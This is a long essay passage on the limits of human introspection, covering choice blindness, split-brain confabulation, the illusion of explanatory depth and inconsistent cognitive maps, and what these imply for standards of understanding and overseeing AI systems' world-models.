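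A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes the related objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may well be a sound defence of introspection, but a shopkeeper who wants to know what will sell still needs to know the causes. A shopper could describe every comparison she made and still not know that rearranging the table would change her choice. The shopkeeper would learn more by moving the stockings and counting which ones people choose. Overseers of an AI system are in much the same position, because they need to know what would change its decisions, whether or not that counts as part of its reasoning.

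Newell and Shanks went further and concluded that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in any of the areas of decision-making they reviewed. In a reply, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but thought the review understated the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accepted the conclusion as far as it concerned an intelligent unconscious, but worried that unwary readers would think it ruled out all unconscious influences.

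### Calculating self-report accuracy

Experiments like the stocking study can show that people make mistakes about their reasons, but they can't measure how much people get right. Self-report accuracy is how closely a person's account of a decision matches the process measured from the decisions themselves. Psychologists had been trying to measure it since before Nisbett and Wilson. For example, they would ask a stockbroker to judge many stocks from a set of indicators. They would then use statistics to work out how much each indicator had influenced the judgments, and compare the result with what the stockbroker said.

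Early studies found little agreement. One study of 13 stockbrokers found a correlation of only 0.34 between the two sets of weights. Nisbett and Wilson were surprised to see any agreement, and suspected that professionals were reciting rules from their training. Recognition tests again gave better results. In a study that Newell and Shanks describe, doctors looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed how they had weighed 13 facts about patients when prescribing drugs ten months earlier. Their three best guesses included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

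Many of the older studies also assumed that everyone weighs all the information and adds it together. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States, in samples that matched the national population in age, race and gender. Of these, 723 made choices and reported how they had made them, and the other 421 were observers.

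The participants who made choices each made 100. In two of the studies they chose between imaginary homes to rent. In a third they chose between real films, and they knew they would have to watch the trailer for one of their picks. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, which discouraged them from rushing.

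The analysis treats each choice as a comparison between the total values of two options. A weight between −1 and 1 represents how much someone cares about an attribute, with a negative weight for something they dislike. An option's value is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. Home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.48.

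This person should usually choose A, but people are not perfectly consistent. The model therefore turns the difference in value into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the two values, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the home with the higher value. This person picks home A about 72% of the time if β is 4, and is equally likely to pick either home if β is 0. The researchers found the weights and the β that best fit each person's 100 choices.

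The researchers also allowed for shortcuts. Some people decide on a single attribute. Others count several attributes equally and ignore the rest, or notice only which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts, alone or together, give five methods besides the full calculation. Only 40% of people used the full calculation, so the older assumption would have misdescribed most of them. To check the analysis, the researchers simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. The analysis recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 to 90% of them.

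After making their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether each shortcut described what they had done. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and their nine fitted weights.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
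| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Square of that mean | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Mean correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than the stockbrokers' 0.34. About half the people in the studies of homes had used a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it, but the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers excluded these people. A correlation also ignores scale, so someone who reported every weight as half its true size would still score 1. The researchers therefore also measured the gap between reported and fitted weights, which averaged 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

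People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Fewer than half named the right method, though they still did clearly better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing. Some of the apparent errors may come from the analysis, which sometimes misidentified the method even for simulated choosers. Still, many people seem to know which attributes mattered to them but not exactly how they combined them.

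### People against observers

Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's criterion by pairing each observer with someone who had already done the task. The observer saw the same options, waited seven seconds, learned which one the other person had picked and clicked on it too. After 100 choices, the observer answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, so any difference in motivation should have favoured them.

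The observers did worse than the choosers. Their mean correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (roughly 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (roughly 0.32). By another measure, the choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and about five times as much for films. The choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that observers will do just as well as choosers, so these results are strong evidence against it, at least for choices of this kind.

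This accuracy is weaker evidence that people observe themselves choosing, because a person may already know that she hates small homes and report that. Morris and colleagues tested this possibility indirectly. If people were relying on such background knowledge, observers who resembled the chooser in things like age should have guessed her reasons better, and people with more experience of renting homes should have reported their own more accurately. Neither was true. But two people of the same age can feel very differently about small homes, so the test could easily have missed the use of background knowledge.

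Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights before they start. If these predictions were as accurate as people's later reports, people could have made the later reports without observing anything while choosing. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards, but they suggest another test, in which experimenters would use a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and then see whether people can report the change. Whether self-knowledge comes from introspection or from long acquaintance with one's own tastes matters little to someone who only wants to predict a person's choices. It matters more for the human standard, because people have no comparable lifetime of acquaintance with an AI system's preferences.

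The observers did poorly because they couldn't work out the weights in their heads. The choices contained enough information for a computer to recover them, so outsiders don't necessarily do worse than the people who made the choices. Earlier experiments that Newell and Shanks review compared the weights people reported with weights calculated from their past judgements, using each to predict judgements that had not been included in the calculation. The calculated weights predicted better in almost every case. Researchers have since made the same comparison with language models.

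### Who knows their own reasons

Decision scientists underestimated how well people know what they care about. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, but the true figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. But the experts also predicted that 36% of people would name their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

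Individual accuracy varied widely around the average, from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tried to predict it with questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, a test of attention, a test of reasoning and many other measures, but none predicted accuracy once they had corrected for the number of comparisons. Each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes, so noise could have hidden a modest relationship. But the researchers found no sign that people who feel they understand themselves give better reports, so we can't judge a stranger's account of a decision by asking how well they know their own mind.

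The experiment also made self-knowledge easier than it often is. A table named every attribute, whereas someone looking round a real apartment may respond to the light or the smell of the hallway without naming it. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose, although not that they would have to report it. People also described their choices in the same terms as the model, as nine weights and a few shortcuts. If someone cared about the kitchen only when the home was large, the model could not represent this and the questions gave them no way to report it. Morris and colleagues argue that such gaps add noise and so make people look less accurate than they are. That is probably true of random errors, but if people simplify their choices in the same way as the model, their agreement with it will overstate their accuracy.

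The study also could not have detected the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson found. The nine attributes did not include an option's place on the screen, and the researchers shuffled the two options to keep place from affecting the other results. They also excluded anyone who picked the same side on more than 80% of the choices, which is a sensible way to remove people who aren't paying attention but would also remove anyone with a very strong preference for whatever is on the right. People can therefore be very accurate about how much they cared about the size of a home and still not notice that they prefer the one on the right. The study also did not test whether people would notice if their choice was secretly switched, as in experiments on choice blindness.

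## False explanations and the illusion of understanding

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden asked people to explain choices they had not made, twenty years before Morris and colleagues published an experiment of the same kind. The results matter for the accuracy requirement in the human standard because, if people can explain a choice they never made as readily as one they did, having a ready explanation is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

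### Explaining a choice nobody made

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick. He had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other one. After the participant pointed, he laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden copy across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant then picked up a picture of the face they had rejected, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen it.

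People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Counting those who said later that they had noticed something raises the total to at most 26%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because someone who catches one swap starts watching for the next. Participants with unlimited time to look at each pair did better than those with two or five seconds, but even when the faces were dissimilar, they caught no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot. Most of the people who missed every swap said afterwards that they would have noticed one.

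Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Nisbett and Wilson could detect an influence only in the group totals of their stocking study, but Johansson's team knew which face each person had chosen, so they could show that some of the explanations were false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as saying they liked a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Most explanations were too general to show which face they were about.

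Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. On average, explanations of swapped faces scored the same as ordinary ones. They were no shorter, and participants laughed no more while giving them. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of cases. However, explanations in both groups averaged under 40 characters, so the raters had little text in which to find a difference.

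This result suggests that an overseer can't tell that an explanation is true from its detail or from the confidence with which someone gives it, just as nobody can tell a real banknote by the features a forger has copied. Johansson and colleagues also mention a radical reading, on which people may be making up their ordinary reasons too, but that doesn't follow from the result any more than the existence of good forgeries means that most banknotes are forged.

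### Swapped jam and swapped opinions

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. People chose between two samples, and the experimenters secretly switched the contents before asking them to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple jam to bitter grapefruit.

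The Lund group then studied opinions. In a survey published in 2012, people rated their agreement with moral statements on a trick questionnaire, which then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. The following year, Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported a similar experiment with voters before a Swedish general election. They altered voters' answers on campaign issues so that the total score put each voter in the opposing political camp. Voters caught no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the total.

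People notice more swaps when they know or care about the options. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) reviews studies in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and adults caught almost all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People also caught more changes to attitudes they held strongly. In the paper's own two experiments, people were more likely to object to a swap if they had been confident about their choice. Strangers' faces are therefore close to the worst case for participants, because they are hard to remember and nothing depended on the choice.

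### Noticing without saying so

Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it, because objecting means telling a scientist that something has gone wrong or admitting a mistake. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. People objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs.

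Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had knowingly given reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen. If so, those eight were not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they say. But this does little to help anyone who has to rely on explanations, since a listener would have heard a plausible false reason whether or not the speaker was sincere.

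In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces and objected to 60% of the swaps. Afterwards they identified only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly identified about 9% of the other pairs as swapped. They may have noticed more swaps and forgotten which of the many similar faces had been swapped, but silent noticing clearly explains less here than with colour photographs.

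Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they widened after swaps whether or not the person objected. An earlier study had found the same thing, and its researchers thought the widening might reflect mental effort in people unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues find this unlikely because so many of their participants said they had noticed. A wider pupil shows that the nervous system responded to the swap, but not that the person knew what had happened.

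The Lund researchers had already considered that some participants might have noticed the swap and said nothing. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that people were not just afraid to speak up. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* likewise reports that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. But people who were reluctant to speak up during the experiment might also be reluctant to admit in an interview that they had noticed. The original figures therefore probably overstate how many people were fooled, though nobody knows by how much.

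### A shovel for the chicken shed

Split-brain patients have had the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, cut to treat severe epilepsy. The surgery leaves the part of the brain that speaks without access to the causes of some of the patient's own actions, whereas in choice blindness an experimenter hides the cause of what people see. Each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. An experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side of the patient's gaze.

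The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described the most famous of these experiments in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so the patient could not say that the shovel was for clearing it. But when Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient answered immediately. Gazzaniga's caption on a Planetary Society page gives the answer as "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

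Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the interpreter, and thinks it is always at work in healthy people too. In one of his examples, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appears at the top on a random 80% of trials. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time, but people look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. That is the expected score for guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient keeps choosing the top. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern, and patients can always produce a theory to justify the search. The game is good evidence that healthy people see patterns that aren't there, but much weaker evidence that they invent reasons for their own actions.

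### How divided are the patients?

Textbooks often describe split-brain patients as having two separate minds, only one of which can speak. In a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), researchers on both sides of this question agree that most patients cannot compare an object on their left with one on their right. But every patient tested could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, and could respond with either hand. When patients in the early studies said they saw nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify it.

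The reviewers disagree about why so much unity remains. Information may cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, or each hemisphere may partly control both arms. One hemisphere may also detect tiny eye or face movements caused by the other. *Visual integration across fixation* argues that the conscious mind remains unified and that only automatic processing is divided. de Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to decide between one mind and two.

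Tests of new patients have since given some support to the older picture. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), including Gazzaniga, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. When the experimenters touched a finger of one patient, TJ, she could show where with the same hand in all 26 trials, but using the other hand to show the matching spot, she succeeded in only 4 of 30.

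TJ also seems to have given a false explanation. She could not arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues call this anecdotal, since she tried only two patterns with her right hand. But it resembles the shovel story, and neither case depends on whether the patient has one mind or two. Confabulation requires only that the cause of an action or failure be missing from the information the patient uses to explain it.

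These cases are weaker evidence about healthy people, whose hemispheres are connected. A fourth patient in the same study still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum and showed no sign of disconnection six years after surgery. According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), scans showed that his brain activity was fully synchronised, as in a normal brain. If so small a remnant can be enough to prevent disconnection, people with the whole structure are in a very different condition from the patient with the shovel. Patients with disconnected hemispheres show that someone can explain an action fluently without any information about its cause. Healthy people can also lack that information, because they forgot it or never attended to it, but only studies of healthy people can show how often they then give a false reason.

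### Rating, explaining and rating again

A world-model also includes beliefs about how things work, and people misjudge how well they understand those things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, showing how each step causes the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

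Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the illusion. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru soon finds out whether they can, but someone thinking about a zip can picture the teeth closing and may mistake this for knowing what closes them.

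Part of the drop may come from how people understand the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" to find out which button to press, not to learn about radio waves. A high first rating may therefore be a fair answer to the easier question of whether someone can operate the device. But people who confuse the two questions could think they understand an AI system's world-model when they have only learned to use the system.

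The illusion has replicated well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. *Too humble for words* calls the drop in self-rated understanding a consistent finding, and describes later research that used the same method to test whether trying to explain the policies they supported made people's political views less extreme.

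### Bicycles that could not be ridden

Ratings show how well people think they understand something, but not whether they are right. In *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson therefore gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then tried to choose the correct version of each from four pictures, so that poor drawing would not count against them. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair how the bicycle works. The most common was running the chain around both wheels, which would require it to stretch whenever the rider steered. The table gives the percentage of people who drew each mistake and, in brackets, the percentage who chose a wrong picture.

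| Group | Frame | Pedals | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 non-cyclists | 13% (33%) | 9% (5%) | 44% (36%) |
| 94 non-cyclists told to think about how a bicycle works | 23% (47%) | 11% (6%) | 50% (43%) |
| 65 cyclists | 3% (8%) | 5% (2%) | 6% (9%) |
| 58 non-cyclists with a real bicycle in view | 2% (7%) | 3% (0%) | 12% (5%) |

Many people left the frame out of their drawings, and Lawson did not count this as a mistake. The multiple-choice pictures therefore give a better idea of how many people were wrong about the frame. Most of the non-cyclists had learned to ride, so they had the tacit knowledge that keeps a rider upright, but that knowledge did not include where the chain goes.

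People did about as well as cyclists when they could look at a real bicycle. Some credited their own knowledge, and one commented, "I realised I knew more about bicycles than I thought". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises a similar concern that search engines and AI systems may lead people to think they already know whatever they can easily look up. If so, people who could ask a readable world-model any question might greatly overestimate how much of it they understood.

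Lawson reports Keil's view that shallow understanding is useful, since a person with limited memory doesn't need to remember the layout of a bicycle when there is nearly always one to look at. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) grants that scientists' understanding may be almost as patchy as everyone else's, and that science somehow works anyway. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand things, because the sense of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding. Keil's defence works well for bicycles, because anyone who is unsure can check, but it doesn't help with a person's own reasons, which nobody can look at directly.

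### How false accounts come to light

The patient with the shovel, many of the people holding the wrong photograph, and the people who put the chain around both wheels all gave an account easily and apparently had no sense that it was false. Other people caught the mistakes because they had better information. Gazzaniga knew about the snow, Johansson and colleagues knew which face each person had chosen, and Lawson knew what a bicycle looks like.

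Rozenblit and Keil's participants are a partial exception. Merely trying to explain a zip made them lower their ratings, so people can check their own understanding by writing out an explanation. But this mostly catches gaps, because people notice when they can't think of the next step but may not notice when they confidently write down a wrong one. Lawson's second group rated their knowledge of bicycles at 4.2 out of 7 before the task and 4.0 afterwards, although 60% of them had made at least one serious mistake in the drawing. One woman who cycled most days drew a frame that would have made steering impossible.

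In that group, people who rated themselves higher beforehand tended to make fewer mistakes, with a correlation of −0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in mistakes. The ratings were a better guide than the sense of insight that Morris and colleagues tested, but far too weak to show whether a particular person's account is right.

To meet the accuracy requirement, people therefore have to check an explanation against something they did not get from it, such as a record of what happened or a prediction that could turn out wrong. Feeling sure or explaining themselves well is not enough. An AI system's explanations of itself need the same check, since language models also give false explanations of their own answers. People rarely check their explanations of their own reasons this way. If an overseer checked an AI system's world-model no more carefully than most people check their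 own, the overseer would fail the accuracy requirement even if every explanation happened to be true.

### Are false reasons useless?

A false explanation of one choice can correctly predict later ones. Someone who wrongly says she chose a face for its dark hair may look for dark hair next time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people sometimes come to prefer the option swapped in for their choice within seconds. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some people's answers to political questions and asked only some of the participants to give arguments for the altered answers. A week later, both groups' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so in the group that had argued for them.

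Not every study has found such changes, and Grassi and colleagues think people who were unsure to begin with may simply change their minds and then forget some of what they first thought. Even if the effect is real, it only helps predict what a person will do next. An overseer investigating a bad decision needs to know what caused it, and a reason the person made up afterwards and then acted on would point to the wrong cause.

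Another objection, which also applies to Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, is that researchers set out to produce these errors. In everyday life, people's choices are rarely swapped in secret, and diners usually notice when a waiter brings the wrong dish. Even split-brain patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged by the operation. That people noticed 13% of the swaps therefore doesn't mean that 87% of everyday explanations are false. Choices that nobody has tampered with give a better estimate of how accurate those explanations are. When Morris and colleagues studied choices between homes, for example, people were fairly accurate about what had mattered to them.

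The experiments show that people often fail to notice false explanations, at least when they don't care much about the choice, but they don't measure how often such explanations occur. In ordinary life this failure may seldom matter, because the obvious reason is usually the right one. It matters more to an overseer, who is most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision looks strange and the obvious reason may not be the real one.

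## What "as understandable as our own world-model" could mean

The human standard is ambiguous because a person can understand something well in one sense and badly in another. Someone who rides a bicycle every day, for example, may still draw its chain around both wheels. To apply the standard, we have to decide what it means to understand a world-model, whether our own or a machine's.

### Four senses of understanding

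A weather forecaster who works with a computer simulation might understand it in four senses:

- **Prediction:** she can use it to work out whether it will rain tomorrow.
- **Description:** she can state what it contains, such as air pressure, humidity and the rules that connect them.
- **Explanation:** she can say why it forecasts rain and not sunshine.
- **Reduction:** she can break its concepts down into basic operations, in this case arithmetic.

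Reduction is not the highest of these, because a full account of a system's parts can leave out the useful explanation of what it does. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, illustrate this with a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that pop back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the entrance and pushes the first. The dominoes in one particular stretch eventually fall if the number has a divisor, but with 641 they never do. An observer who had tracked every domino could explain this only by saying that the neighbouring dominoes hadn't fallen either. The useful explanation is that 641 is prime, which the observer could miss even with a perfect record of the dominoes.

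Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily check that each step of the proof is valid but struggle to understand why anyone would have thought of taking it.

Gupta and Pruthi ask whether an AI system that has a world-model thereby understands the world. Their examples also apply to an overseer trying to understand the system. They consider the reply that a world-model could include the fact that 641 is prime, and object that the idea of a world-model would then explain less and be harder to test. This objection matters less to an overseer, who can use any concept that helps. The domino example also gives Ruthenis some support, since a short description of what the dominoes do with thousands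 of numbers would almost have to mention primes.

People understand their own minds much better in some of these ways than in others. They constantly use their world-models to make predictions. They can describe part of what their world-models contain and correctly explain some of their judgements, though they also give false explanations without noticing. They can reduce almost nothing, as Ruthenis concedes.

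Neural networks almost reverse this pattern. Anyone can use one to make predictions, and engineers can trace any output back through every multiplication and addition, which is far more than anyone can do with a thought. Reducing a concept is harder, because someone first has to find it in the network. If understanding meant only predicting with a model or tracing its outputs to basic operations, existing neural networks would already meet the human standard. Ruthenis proposed the standard because nobody can interpret these networks, so it makes sense only as a standard for description and explanation.

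### Using a concept and reading it

Someone who expects the cat to knock over a glass thinks with the concept "cat" without needing to look up what it contains. But nobody can think with a concept in a machine's world-model until they have learned it. We can call this the ownership problem. Ruthenis's existence proof is that the human mind can read the world-model it contains. But a computer can run compiled machine code, and this doesn't show that a programmer could read it. The human example may likewise show only that a mind can use its own model, not that anyone could understand it from outside.

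Ruthenis could answer that people can combine their concepts at will as well as run them. One of Ruthenis's examples is a triangular lightbulb, which most people have never thought about but can imagine immediately. This is decent evidence that human concepts are separate parts that fit together, as a symbolic model requires. It is much weaker evidence that the parts are readable, since people can imagine the bulb without knowing how they recognise triangles.

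A better reply is that people often learn models they didn't start out with. Students learn physics from textbooks, and programmers learn their way around huge programs that other people wrote. In *Synthesizing Standalone World Models Part 4*, Ruthenis argues that all of science relies on people being able to represent the world this way. A commenter on *Research Agenda* objected that a powerful model would be too complex to read, citing a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg which implies that more capable predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in their head, but people use it easily by looking up only the page they need.

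That is a good answer to the worry about size, but Wikipedia is readable partly because its writers and readers already share most of their concepts. Programmers likewise help one another by giving variables names like "price" and adding comments. Without these, a program runs the same but takes much longer to understand. Textbooks also tell readers what a theory is meant to explain. Gupta and Pruthi use the philosopher Karl Popper's example of Niels Bohr's 1913 theory that electrons can occupy only certain orbits around the nucleus and jump between them. The rule seems arbitrary until the reader learns that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. If a machine produced the rule by compressing data, as Ruthenis proposes, no such explanation would come with it. A reader could still work out the connection, because the frequencies would follow from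 the rule, but it would take more work than reading a textbook.

People can therefore learn an external model, at least when somebody has organized it for them. When they succeed, they begin to think with its concepts and so form their own copy of it, which may be wrong. Physics teachers regularly meet students who can recite Newton's laws but still expect a moving object to stop when nothing is pushing it. An overseer who had studied an AI system's world-model might likewise be relying on a faulty copy.

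People can experiment on an external model in a way they can't with their own beliefs. The program-code models in *One Life to Learn* are small, but a reader can change one line, run the same case again and see what happens. The ownership problem makes an external model harder to learn than one's own, but it may still be easier to check.

### Does a person have one world-model?

Each person may not have a single world-model to compare with the AI system's. Ruthenis describes human world-models as "lazy", meaning that they store knowledge in parts and combine them only when needed. If so, nobody could list everything their world-model contains, because most of it, like the triangular lightbulb, doesn't exist until they think of it. At best, they could describe the parts and how they combine.

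Lionel Wong and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models*. People read short accounts of who had beaten whom at tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon. They judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried (or, in the biathlon, how well they had shot) and who would win the next match. In the last of three experiments, the accounts also included details that other participants had made up, such as an energy drink or a stomach virus. The researchers' system answered the same questions by writing a small program for each account.

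The system's answers matched people's answers about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. A language model without such a program did worse overall, especially when the accounts included the invented details. It seemed to overreact to surprises, so one defeat could make it treat a fast athlete as slow.

These results fit the idea that people build a small model for each problem, but they don't prove it. Someone with one enormous world-model who used only the relevant part might give the same answers. The comparison also used answers pooled across participants, and only 20 people judged the accounts in the last experiment.

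Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, goes much further in his book *The Mind Is Flat*. According to a review by Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), Chater thinks we find it hard to explore the depths of our minds because there aren't any. He compares people to judges who decide each new case by reinterpreting earlier ones, and regards talk of beliefs and desires as fiction. On this view, a man who explains why he took a job is improvising again, not reporting a hidden motive, however hard he searches for one.

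*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), which Chater co-wrote, gives a more cautious version. It leaves open whether people observe their own thinking or infer it from the results. If they infer it, their accounts may often be wrong but still useful, partly because a reason someone has put into words influences what they do next.

The review in Times Higher Education raises an objection based on memory. Past experiences leave traces that push a person's later decisions in a consistent direction, and a lasting push does much of what we expect a desire to do. The experiments on choosing homes and films support this objection to some extent. People chose consistently enough for a computer to work out what they cared about, so something fairly stable must have guided them, at least for the length of the session. Chater could reply that a judge who follows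 precedent is consistent too. The remaining disagreement would mainly be about whether a store of precedents counts as mental depth. Either way, there is something to describe, though it may look more like a collection of old cases than a list of beliefs.

### A maze that no map fits

Knowledge of places seems more likely to form a single model, since most people feel they have something like a map in their heads. *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual hedge maze that people explored on foot while wearing a headset. The maze had two invisible "wormholes". Anyone who walked into one came out in another part of the maze, turned by 90 degrees, without seeing any break in the scenery. After people had learned where eight objects were, the researchers removed the hedges and asked them to walk straight from one object to another.

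In an ordinary version of the maze, people set off within 4 degrees of the right direction on average. In the wormhole maze, their shortcuts to objects near a wormhole were off by an average of 37 degrees, towards where the wormhole made the object seem to be. Their directions between pairs of objects were also inconsistent. On a map with fixed compass directions, the direction from one object to another is exactly opposite to the direction back. In the wormhole maze, people's two directions were an average of 75 degrees away from being opposite, compared with 9 degrees in the ordinary maze.

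Nobody in this experiment reported noticing anything odd, and only one of 11 people did in a second experiment. People in the wormhole maze also willingly sketched it from memory with no crossing paths, although drawing that maze on a flat sheet requires some paths to cross. Their sketches showed 72% of the paths between neighbouring objects, so they had some value as descriptions, but they left out the inconsistency that sent people in the wrong direction.

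Warren and colleagues concluded that people store a network of places and paths, with rough lengths and angles that need not agree with one another. But when Baumann and Mallot reanalysed the data in *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023), they found that a single flat map, suitably distorted, predicted people's shortcuts equally well. They measured each direction from the path the person started on, so their map did not need a fixed north.

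Other experiments haven't settled the matter. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, McAvan and McNamara (2026) had 32 people walk between two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre, which is impossible in a real building. Nobody mentioned the overlap afterwards. When people arranged the objects on a map, they turned the oblong rooms into nearly square ones that fitted side by side. Their average error when pointing from one object to another from memory was 45 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for people who had visited possible rooms. McAvan and McNamara concluded that people form a sound map of each room but combine these maps into an inconsistent whole.

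The answer may depend on the task. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) found that people could choose good routes through a virtual labyrinth but, in the same sessions, were very bad at pointing to the places they were walking to. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, a review by Peer, Brunec and colleagues, suggests that one person may have both a map and a network of routes and use whichever suits the situation.

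The participants could not have settled this dispute by introspection, since nearly all of them missed the wormholes. Even with recordings of where everyone walked, the researchers arrived at two different descriptions that fit the data. A description of a world-model can therefore predict well and still be wrong about what is inside the model. To choose between two such descriptions, researchers need to find a case where their predictions differ, as linguists do with odd sentences.

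### One person, three thresholds

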